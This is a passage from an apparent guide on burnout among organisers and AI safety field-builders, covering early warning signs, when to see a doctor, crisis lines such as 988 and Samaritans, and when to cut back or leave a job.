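Greenberg's respondents advised acting before burnout becomes severe. Early signs include losing some motivation, sleeping badly and waking up stressed every day. Some people may first notice that they are irritable, like the Wisconsin organiser who became sullen with colleagues. A bad week is normal, but someone whose bad week turns into a month should tell someone and drop a task.

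Seeing a doctor is sensible for anyone whose low mood or loss of interest has lasted two weeks. The doctor can also check for physical causes of exhaustion, such as anaemia or a thyroid problem.

Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm, can't look after themselves, or is losing touch with reality needs professional help the same day, from emergency services, a doctor or a crisis line. In the US, people can call or text 988. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. A peer group isn't a substitute for professional help, and the CBT Lab doesn't accept people in acute crisis.

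### When the job is the problem

Good habits can't fix a badly designed job. If a fellowship manager has two 40-hour weeks to read 400 applications at ten minutes each, the reading takes 67 hours and leaves 13 for everything else. Stopping work at six to go climbing doesn't reduce that workload. Therapy might help the manager ask for a second reader, but someone else has to approve the request.

Cutting back makes sense when a burned-out person still likes the work and someone has the authority to reduce their workload. They should ask for a specific change by a specific date, such as no evening events from next month. Time off is a useful test, because someone who recovers on holiday but feels just as bad within days of returning probably needs a different job, or a very different version of the current one.

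It is time for someone to leave if the deadline passes and nothing has changed, or if their health keeps getting worse. Nobody needs to wait for a deadline to leave a job where they face harassment.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* adds that people should stop if they rationally conclude that their work is too unlikely to help. This is good advice for someone who is well, but burnout itself makes people feel ineffective. Before acting on that conclusion, an exhausted field-builder should compare it with what they thought a year ago and ask someone outside the organisation who knows the work. Being unable to do the work without getting ill is also reason enough to leave, even if they haven't shown that the work is useless.
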